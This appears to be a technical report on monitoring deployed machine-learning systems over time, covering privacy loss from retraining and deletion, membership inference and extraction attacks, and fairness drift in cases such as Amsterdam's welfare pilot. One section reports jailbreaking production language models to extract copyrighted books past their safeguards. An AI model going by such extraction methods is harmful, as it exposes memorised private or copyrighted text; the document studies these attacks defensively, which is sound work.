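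| Trainings on the same customer | Total ε, simple addition | Total ε, advanced theorem | Most members an attack could identify while wrongly naming 0.1% of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.27% |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.5% |
| 260 | 26 | 10.5 | almost 100% |

The advanced theorem gives the lower total only from the 29th training onwards. After five years, both totals are too high to be useful guarantees. They no longer rule out an attack that identifies almost everyone, though an actual attack might identify fewer people. To keep the year's total at 1 by simple addition, the bank would have to train at about ε = 0.02 each week, and the extra noise would make the model less accurate. Retraining less often or dropping older payments would also reduce the total privacy loss.

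Both formulas assume that the bank fixes the number of trainings and the value of ε in advance. A bank that retrains whenever a drift detector raises an alarm fixes neither. Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for this case. A privacy odometer gives a running upper limit on the loss, and a privacy filter stops further use of the data before the loss exceeds a fixed budget. They prove that adding up the actual values of ε still works for both, but that putting those values into the advanced formula afterwards can give a false limit. A valid filter can come close to the advanced formula. An odometer sometimes has to give a slightly higher figure because, like a confidence sequence, its limit must hold at every moment, not just at the end.

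A tracker's precision also depends on the information it can use. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) compare trackers that use only the plan for releasing data, trackers that also use a record of which private procedures actually ran, and trackers that use the released results as well. They prove that each added level of information can allow arbitrarily many more releases under the same guarantee. They built their examples to show this, so the usual gain could be much smaller. They also warn that a decision to stop can itself reveal information if it depends on the results, and that some natural-looking stopping rules fail for this reason. The bank should at least log the settings of every training run that took place, including failed experiments if anyone outside saw the results.

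A system that publishes a running total can reduce its total privacy loss by changing where it adds noise. Dwork and others studied this problem, called continual observation, in 2010. Suppose the bank publishes the number of frauds so far every week for a year. If it adds fresh noise to each total, a fraud in the first week affects all 52 of them. The bank could instead add noise to the counts for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks and build the totals from those. The total for week 13 would combine blocks of 8, 4 and 1. Each fraud falls into at most six blocks, so if each noisy count uses ε = 0.1, the maximum total privacy loss is 0.6 instead of 5.2. No published total combines more than five noisy counts. This method suits sums, but doesn't directly help a bank that retrains a model from scratch.

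### Comparing two versions of a model

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) tested how much a model update reveals about the new data. The researchers updated image classifiers with one extra picture and gave an attacker only the models' output probabilities before and after. The attacker identified the new picture's label 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 68% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits). Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. After an update with 100 photographs, the attacker identified the most common label among them 29% of the time. Salem and colleagues call this a simplified setting, and a bank that adds 100,000 payments a week presumably reveals much less about each one.

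A large update does not reliably hide a small secret, though. In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on 20 million words of online comments, then retrained it with 940 discussion-group messages added. One phrase occurred six times in those messages. A search that compared the two versions of the model ranked the phrase second, while the same search on the new version alone did not place it in the top 10,000. In tests with planted phrases, adding harmless text to the update made almost no difference, even when there was as much of it as in the original training data.

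A final round of training on public text helped, cutting one planted phrase's exposure score from 3.27 to 0.26, out of a possible 5. This works only if nobody outside gets the version of the model from before that round. Showing users fewer of the model's output probabilities also made the attack less effective. Differential privacy helped too, but it took a lot of computing and made the models less useful.

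An owner who fine-tunes a public model, training it further on private data, cannot hide the original version. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports recovering fine-tuning text word for word by comparing the output probabilities of the two models. Correcting existing records can also leak information. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023), changes in a model's confidence revealed which records an owner had altered and how.

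### When deletion exposes the deleted record

Suppose a bank reports that its customers hold £5,000,000 in savings, deletes one customer's data on request, and then reports £4,988,000. Anyone who saw both figures knows the customer had £12,000. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) uses a similar calculation to explain how deleting a record can harm the person it describes.

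Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, found the same problem in linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. Ordinary membership inference did little better than guessing on a linear model trained on income data. But when the researchers deleted one record at a time, an attacker who had the model's parameters from before and after a deletion, plus other data from the same population, could reconstruct the deleted record almost perfectly.

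Experiments on language models show how much this depends on what the attacker has kept. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on several collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to recover the rest. The table gives the percentage of deleted texts that the attacker recovered exactly.

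| Collection and model | With the new version only | With the old version only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE, Llama2-7b | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU, Llama2-7b | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP, Llama2-7b | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Deletion worked very well against anyone who had only the new version of the model. It made privacy worse only when an attacker also had the old version or had saved its output probabilities. Refusing deletion requests would be a poor response to that risk, because every user of the undeleted model could then recover what the middle column shows. It would be better to control who can copy a model.

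Deletion can also affect people who didn't ask for it. According to *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), a record that is safe from membership inference today may become vulnerable once other people's records are deleted. An attacker could even choose which deletions to request to expose a particular person. A test that finds a customer's record safe is therefore valid only for the dataset tested. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists several defences, including less detailed outputs, differential privacy and postponing deletions. But while deletions are postponed, the model goes on using data that customers have asked the bank to remove.

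### Models that forget

Further training can also improve privacy. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted made-up records in training data, removed them partway through and measured how quickly the traces faded. Their measure, exposure, compares the planted record with all the others that could have been chosen:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted record).

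If a model ranks the planted record as the most likely of 1,024 candidates, the record's exposure is 10. If the model ranks it 512th, its exposure is 1, about the level expected by chance. In a speech-recognition model, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 training steps after the removal, which made the records about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, average exposure was about 2.

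Models took longer to forget unusual records and records seen many times, so forgetting gives the least protection to the customers who stand out most. It also protects less against an attacker who knows more about the training. When Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the whole training set and the exact order of training, membership inference on a small image model was still 97% accurate after 95 more passes through the data.

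The bank would get little of this benefit from weekly retraining. The experiments released only the final model, but weekly releases would give attackers copies before the traces have faded. If the bank retrains on all its past payments, it also never stops training on the old ones.

### Extraction from production language models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered nearly word for word in one run on each model, and how many jailbreak attempts they needed to start the extraction.

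| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the results do not rank the models. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. A famous book probably appears many times in the training data, and models memorise repeated text much more readily. The study is therefore strong evidence that safeguards can fail to stop extraction, but weak evidence about whether a private letter that appears only once could be extracted.

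Fine-tuning may lead a model to reproduce text that it had seemed unwilling or unable to repeat. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) measured how much of 81 books several models could reproduce, and reports that fine-tuning raised its main measure by 2.5 to more than 15 times. In the most extreme cases, it reached 85% to 90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that these figures are invalid. Cooper, who also worked on the study of production models, points out that the measure counts any match of five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The fine-tuning study also generated roughly 100 times as much text as each book contains, using prompts that summarised the passages in detail.

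Cooper accepts that some of the matches were genuine and ran to hundreds of words, and that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text. The effect of fine-tuning is therefore credible, but its size is unknown. Owners who run such tests should set a minimum match length in advance and run the same test on similar text the model has never seen. Without that comparison, a model could appear to leak more only because it is more fluent.

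### Membership inference at scale

The best membership attacks compare the target with many similar models that the attacker trains with and without the record in question. This takes so much compute for language models that researchers long relied on weaker attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test a strong attack. For models trained for one pass on an amount of data typical for their size, the attack's ROC-AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating the data increased the risk. Against one small model, the attack scored 0.62 after a single pass through the data, and 0.74 when the model trained twice on half as much.

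The same study found no correlation between the success of membership inference and extraction attacks. A bank that tests its model against only one of these attacks can't assume the model is safe from the other.

Models look much more private when tested with weaker attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, ran six published attacks on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and got scores between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than chance. The models differ from those in the larger study, but the contrast suggests that a weak attack can miss a real leak. Strong attacks may also become easier to run. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that learns from existing fine-tuned models whose training data are known, so the attacker doesn't have to train new models for comparison.

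Average scores can also hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has a ROC-AUC of only 0.505. For this reason, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the share of members identified at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The bank should test whether attacks can identify whole customers as well as single payments. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that attacks on language models can succeed when they combine evidence from many documents, and attacks might combine evidence from a customer's payments in the same way.

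### Tests that detect dates instead of membership

A membership test needs records that were in the training data, called members, and similar ones that were not. When researchers can't see how a company chose its training data, they often use old documents as members and documents written after training ended as non-members. An attack can then succeed just by distinguishing old text from new.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compared published attacks with blind tests, which don't use the model at all. One popular dataset uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, while a simple program that used only which words each page contained identified 94.7%. Blind tests beat the best reported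 attack on all eight datasets in the paper.

Even a gap of one month matters, since research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain certain terms, including "GPT-4". *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) and *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) also traced apparent attack successes to differences in date.

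This error is especially dangerous in monitoring because it grows over time. Suppose the bank tests the same model every year, using its original training payments as members and the latest payments as non-members. As payments drift, the two groups become easier to tell apart, and the attack's score rises. The bank would conclude that its model was leaking more, although only the payments had changed.

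Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of training. If a developer shuffles the data and saves a copy of the model partway through training, the records used just before and just after that point come from the same distribution. Their blind tests on such records scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is close to chance, as it should be. The bank can more easily leave a random sample of customers out of the training data. The sample must be random for a membership test, although a test of accuracy should split the data by date. The bank must also keep those customers out of every later version, or they will become members.

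### What the bank can monitor

The bank should repeat its membership and extraction tests whenever it releases a new model version or a stronger attack appears. Each time, it should include older versions that outsiders may still have, test pairs of versions together, and run a blind test to check for a date gap.

Planted records make these audits more precise. The bank could invent 2,000 customers, add 1,000 of them at random to the training data and test whether an attack can tell which ones were added. Suppose the attack flags 100 of the added customers and 10 of the others. If δ is negligible, the formula for differential privacy implies that ε is at least ln(100/10), or 2.3. After allowing for chance in both counts, ε is at least about 1.5. If the bank had claimed ε = 1 for each customer, the audit would have found a mistake in the mathematics or the software. The invented customers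 should include some unusual ones, since those are the easiest to expose. The bank must also make sure that the invented records don't distort its fraud decisions.

The bank's ledger of ε and δ must cover every release. A single release without differential privacy has no finite ε, so the total no longer bounds the privacy loss of anyone whose data that release used.

An audit measures how much a particular attack can extract, and the ledger gives an upper limit for any attack. The actual privacy loss may be anywhere between the two. If an audit implies an ε of at least 0.6 and the ledger's total is 4.0, the bank doesn't know whether its customers are close to safe or whether a better attack would expose many of them.

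Query logs may reveal an attack in progress. Naveed and colleagues list data leakage and model theft among the problems that can arise once a model is in use, but find that methods for monitoring responsible use are less mature than those for monitoring drift and performance. An attacker might send thousands of nearly identical requests, or send the same batch of inputs before and after an update, as in *Updates-Leak*. Ordinary software testing can produce similar patterns, so an alarm needs investigation. The logs are also personal data, which the bank must protect.

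An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, or save a model's answers long before an update makes them useful. Someone who has a copy of the model can attack it without sending the bank any requests. So even if the bank finds nothing suspicious in its logs, someone may still be attacking the model. The bank also can't retrain a copy it doesn't control, or delete a customer's data from it.

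## Tracking unequal error rates between groups over time

Like privacy attacks, a model's everyday mistakes can affect some customers more than others. At release, the bank's payment screen wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments in both groups. Suppose that a year later the rate has fallen to 0.75% in group A and doubled to 2% in group B.

| | Honest payments per week | Wrongly flagged at release | Wrongly flagged a year later |
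|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 79,200 | 792 (1%) | 594 (0.75%) |
| Group B | 19,800 | 198 (1%) | 396 (2%) |
| All | 99,000 | 990 (1%) | 990 (1%) |

The total is still 990, so a monitor of the overall false-positive rate shows no change. If the model still catches 90% of the frauds in each group, its overall precision, F1 and accuracy also stay the same. But the model is now 2.7 times as likely to flag an honest payment from group B as one from group A. The bank can detect this only by calculating rates for each group separately.

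### Three measures of a gap

The error-rate gap is the difference between groups in the false-positive or false-negative rate. At the bank, the false-positive gap has grown from zero to 1.25 percentage points. The selection-rate gap is the difference in the share of all payments flagged, rightly or wrongly. The calibration gap is the difference in how well the model's scores match actual fraud rates. If 20% of the payments scored 0.20 are fraudulent in group A but 34% are in group B, that score is accurate for group A but too low for group B.

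These measures can move in different directions because they depend differently on how common fraud is. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, start from this identity for each group:

selection rate = fraud rate × recall + (1 − fraud rate) × false-positive rate.

Suppose fraud in group B doubles through pure label shift, so the model's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The error-rate gap remains zero, but the model flags more of group B's payments, and a larger share of those flags are correct. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which group B's false-positive rate doubled.

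| Group B, per week | At release | Fraud doubles | False-positive rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Honest payments flagged | 198 | 196 | 396 |
| Share of payments flagged | 1.9% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47.6% | 64.7% | 31.3% |

The selection rate is almost the same in the last two columns, but the model treats honest customers worse only in the last one. The bank can't tell which of the two changes has happened from selection rates alone, just as it can't from the overall share of payments flagged. When fraud doubles, the error rates stay the same but calibration gets worse. A payment from group B that scores 0.20 now has about a 34% chance of being fraudulent.

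Asiaee and Aryan prove that when fraud rates change, a useful model with fixed cut-offs can't keep selection rates equal unless the changes happen to balance exactly. An owner who has promised equal selection rates should therefore expect to adjust the cut-offs, while one who has promised equal error rates may not need to. This depends on fraud still looking the same within each group, which stops being true as soon as fraudsters adapt. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that estimating fairness without labels is very hard in general, and that theorems limit what any method can do.

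### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, defined fairness drift as a change in performance that differs between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it in 1,739,666 operations on US military veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on the 2013 cases to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs did not include race.

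The researchers then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White ones and women with men. Their measures included accuracy, error rates and calibration. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever a drift detector detected that its calibration had worsened for patients overall. This happened twice for the mortality model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model.

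Accuracy and calibration declined in all three original models. The gaps between groups followed no single pattern.

| Model | Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Widened, though both groups' accuracy improved |
| Readmission | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Stayed near its original size |
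| Mortality | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia | Calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable |

The models were more accurate for women from the start, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that they favoured women. But complications were rarer among women, so the models could score well by correctly predicting no complications. In 2013 the readmission model caught a smaller share of readmissions among women than among men, by 14 percentage points. The pneumonia model's gap was 18 points in the same direction, though that figure is very uncertain.

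Updating could also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The recalibrated readmission model was more accurate than the original in later years, but it identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

In the last row of the table, the pneumonia model's calibration stayed the same for women and got worse for men. This narrowed the gap, which Davis and colleagues describe as improved fairness. It fits the usual definition, under which the ideal gap is zero, but many men received worse predictions and no woman received a better one. Philosophers call this levelling down. It might matter to women if the two groups were competing for a fixed number of beds and the scores decided who got them, but it helps nobody when a calculator tells each patient their own risk. When the researchers recalibrated the model, predictions improved for both sexes. They improved more for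 men, so the gap was wider than in the neglected version, but the recalibrated model is plainly better.

The gap in error rates between groups can narrow because one group is doing worse. The system's owner should therefore compare each group's error rate with its own baseline before looking at the gap, and the monitor should report this kind of narrowing as a decline.

The individual trends are less certain than the overall pattern. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. They call the study exploratory.

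### Gaps that move while the outputs stand still

Unequal treatment can change even when a system's outputs are frozen. Cook County, Illinois, values each home for property tax and keeps that value for three years. Cheaper homes have long been assessed too high relative to their sale prices, so their owners pay tax at a higher effective rate. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) estimates how much lower the ratio of assessed value to sale price is for more expensive homes. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, the estimate implies that a home worth twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower. Before the next reassessment, the difference had shrunk to about 23%. The county had not changed its assessed values, but sale prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods and had partly caught up with the assessed values there.

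The county then introduced a machine-learning model, one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the inequality between cheap and expensive homes, although the statistical evidence is borderline in some versions of the analysis. In the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem there, and the boom in the cheapest neighbourhoods stalled that year, which left the new values too high. A study of only one of these areas could easily have attributed the effects of the housing market to the model.

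### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to remove a bias from its Smart Check model before release, then found the opposite bias in live use. The city built the model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. City staff would check every application it flagged, and they also made the final decisions, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

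Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Here, a flag is wrong if the application did not need investigation.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
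| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This made the disparity look smaller than the false-positive rate in the third row would have. Overall, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged.

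To correct the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. In a new test, the nationality gap almost disappeared. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city then tested the model on live applications for a few months in 2023. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The original model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check also flagged more applications than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that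 needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, a difference of 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.9. The pilot is therefore much stronger evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the model had a lasting bias against women.

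Stopping the pilot did not remove the bias either, because the city had found that its caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Monitoring needs to include the same error rates for the process the system replaced, so that the system's owner can judge whether switching it off would help.

The correction also harmed full-time parents, a group the city had not considered. They were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the new weights widened that gap. When groups differ in how often they need investigation, only a perfect model can make them equal on every measure. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

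### Feedback loops

A model's decisions can also shape the data its owner later uses to judge and retrain it. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will happen, police patrol there, and the crimes they discover become data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple version of this loop with one officer and two areas.

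Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. A visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Each discovery adds one crime to that area's record. If patrols were proportional to actual crime, the officer would visit area B 11/21 of the time, or 52.4%.

If the two records start equal, area B supplies on average 52.4% of the new crimes, which is its true share. But these discoveries send the officer to area B more often. When area B gets 52.4% of the visits, it supplies 54.8% of the new crimes, and at 54.8% of the visits, it supplies 57.1%. Ensign and colleagues prove that area B eventually gets all of the patrols. Even if the two areas have identical crime rates, the patrols settle on a split that depends on the early records and luck.

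The proof concerns the very long run. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes and the software never discards any, area B still gets only about 60% of the patrols when the record has grown to about 14,000 crimes. Larger differences in crime rates speed up the process. Training only on recent data does too, because the early, balanced records drop out. In a simulation based on drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, with old records gradually disappearing, the patrols converged within 1,000 days on a single district whose fair share was 56.7%.

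The forecasts would look increasingly accurate when compared with recorded crime, because nearly all of that crime would come from the area the software had chosen.

Data that don't depend on the patrols help a great deal. If residents also report crimes from both areas at the true rates, and the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, area B's long-run share in the first example is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some discoveries. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. This uses the same principle as weighting audited payments by their chance of selection. Both remedies assume that reports and discoveries reflect true crime, but people in some areas report much less of it.

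Evidence on the size of the effect in real cities is mixed. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing with crime records from Baltimore. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations, the loop sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier work on Oakland had found. Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2018 randomised trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after years of retraining.

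The bank's payment screen could enter a similar loop. If it flags more of group B's payments, investigators will find more of group B's frauds, and a model retrained on those findings may treat the group as even riskier. Customers' fraud reports help limit this effect, like the residents' reports, though some customers report less than others. Randomly auditing unflagged payments in both groups is a more dependable way to limit it.

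### Groups too small to measure

Splitting the data into groups makes each group's estimated error rate less precise. The standard error of a rate p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 1% false-positive rate, that is 0.44 percentage points with 500 legitimate payments and 0.07 with 19,800.

With 500 payments, the bank would expect five false flags at the original rate and ten if the rate had doubled. An alarm set at ten false flags would go off wrongly in about 3% of weeks and would detect a real doubling only about 54% of the time. With 19,800 payments, a doubled rate would be 14 standard errors above the old one, so the bank would almost certainly detect it. The bank can use close to 19,800 payments because investigators check every flag and nearly all unflagged payments are honest. Missed frauds are harder to track because group B has only 200 frauds a week.

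Many audits have too few cases to detect a gap between groups reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, calculates that a test with 500 patients per group has a 9% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points in the share of cases caught, compared with 88% for a test with 12,000 per group. All 78 groups in its own benchmark had fewer than 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

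The number of cases can also overstate the evidence. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison by race rested on 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, from only 38 and 24 patients. One bank customer with an unusual job might account for dozens of false flags, so the bank should count customers as well as payments. *Same Model, Different People* also tested whether changing only how computers carried out a model's arithmetic affected whether the model passed a fairness limit. Doing so changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the limit and none of the 43 clearer verdicts.

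When an owner compares many groups, the largest gap between them partly reflects chance. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that sampling noise inflates several common summaries of the differences between groups. If ten groups of 500 all have a true error rate of 1%, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points. A system may therefore seem less fair when its owner starts reporting on more groups.

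Alarms that accumulate evidence over time help with noise, but their results can be hard to interpret. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a cumulative-sum alarm to 21 models that the researchers had adjusted to reduce a fairness gap, with a limit of 0.1. Nine set off the alarm within two steps because the adjustment had never brought their gap under the limit. Five did so seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and seven never did, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to nearly 0.13. An early alarm may mean the system was unfair at release, and a lack of alarm may mean a breach was too brief or too small to register.

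### Intersections, missing data and changing categories

Checking one characteristic at a time can hide a serious disparity. Suppose four equally large groups, and a system that wrongly flags 2% of migrant women, 2% of non-migrant men and nobody else. The rate is 1% for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike, so comparing by gender or by migrant status shows no difference. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, raised this objection to Smart Check before the pilot, warning that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off.

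However, there is soon too little data to check every combination, because five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups. Even the surgical study, with 1.7 million operations, could include only Black and White patients in its racial comparison. It had fewer than 300 operations a quarter on Native American and Alaskan Native patients, which means about three deaths at the overall death rate of 1%.

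Some groups are too small for any statistical test to detect a difference. If a system refuses half of all applicants, four refusals out of four would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, so a group of four can never produce a result at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this boundary for groups of different sizes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends recording such a group as unresolved, not as fair, and publishing its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The system's owner can then collect more data, combine similar groups or examine the process, for instance by checking whether any of the model's inputs stand in for group membership.

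Often the owner doesn't know which group a person belongs to, and asking raises privacy questions, so many studies use a substitute. Liu used the share of minority residents in a neighbourhood, reasoning that unfair valuations in a segregated city are likely to vary by neighbourhood. For other purposes, a substitute can seriously understate a gap. Suppose the bank guesses its customers' groups and gets 10% of each group wrong. Group A's payments outnumber group B's by four to one, so nearly a third of the payments it assigns to group B really belong to group A. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the false flags, the measured gap in the payment example would be 0.83 points instead of 1.25. If the guesses become less accurate over time, perhaps because people move house, the gap will seem to narrow.

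Categories also change. A form may add an option for mixed ancestry, or a bank may begin to offer joint accounts. The mortgage data in *Same Model, Different People* have a "Joint" category for applications whose two applicants belong to different groups. When people move between categories, the measured gap can change suddenly even though the model treats each person as before. The same thing happens when an owner applies a model to new people. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a hospital's suicide-risk model for which staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one at risk. The number rose to 136 when the hospital extended the model to many more patients, but it was still about 22 among the kind of patients the model originally covered.

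To distinguish the effect of a changed definition from real drift, the bank should keep customers' original answers and calculate the gap under both the old and new definitions for several months. If the gap jumps only under the new definition, the change in definition caused the jump.

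## Checking how robustness, privacy and fairness affect one another

Fixing one property can damage another. Suppose the bank finds that its payment screen flags too many honest customers in group B, and retrains the model to close the gap. The new model may reveal more about who was in the training data, or let through attacks that the old one stopped. If the bank repeats only the fairness test, it will miss these problems.

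Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from four studies published in 2019 and 2020, mostly of small models. Later researchers have complicated one of their findings and treated another as an unsolved problem. The other two findings are best read as warnings about what to test.

### Hardened models and membership inference

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs changed slightly to cause errors. With photographs, the model learns to give the same answer for each training picture and slight variations of it. Each picture then shapes more of the model's behaviour, so the model may treat its training pictures noticeably differently from new ones, a difference that membership inference relies on.

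*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compares two classifiers for the CIFAR-10 photographs, one hardened against adversarial examples and one ordinary. The hardened classifier was right on 99% of its training pictures and 87% of new ones, and the ordinary one on 100% and 95%. A simple attack could guess that a picture was in the training data whenever the model classified it correctly. The attack's advantage, which is the share of training pictures it identifies minus the share of new pictures it mistakes for training pictures, would be 12 points against the hardened classifier and 5 against the ordinary one.

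The researchers then ran stronger attacks on models with six different defences, and every defence raised the risk. Compared with an undefended model, the attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on pictures of faces, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 and twice on pictures of clothing. These multiples mean little without the advantage against the undefended model, since 4.5 times an advantage of 2 points would be only 9 points.

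Results from 2019 image classifiers give the bank a reason to repeat the membership test after hardening its fraud model, although they can't be used to estimate how much the hardened model would leak. An early sign that is easy to check is a wider gap between the model's accuracy on training customers and on other customers. The bank should choose those other customers at random from the same period, because drift also widens the gap.

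### Hardened models and difficult cases

Adversarial training can also help some classes of input much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network normally and adversarially on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in each class. The table shows error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
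|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, normal training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Pictures under attack, normal training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

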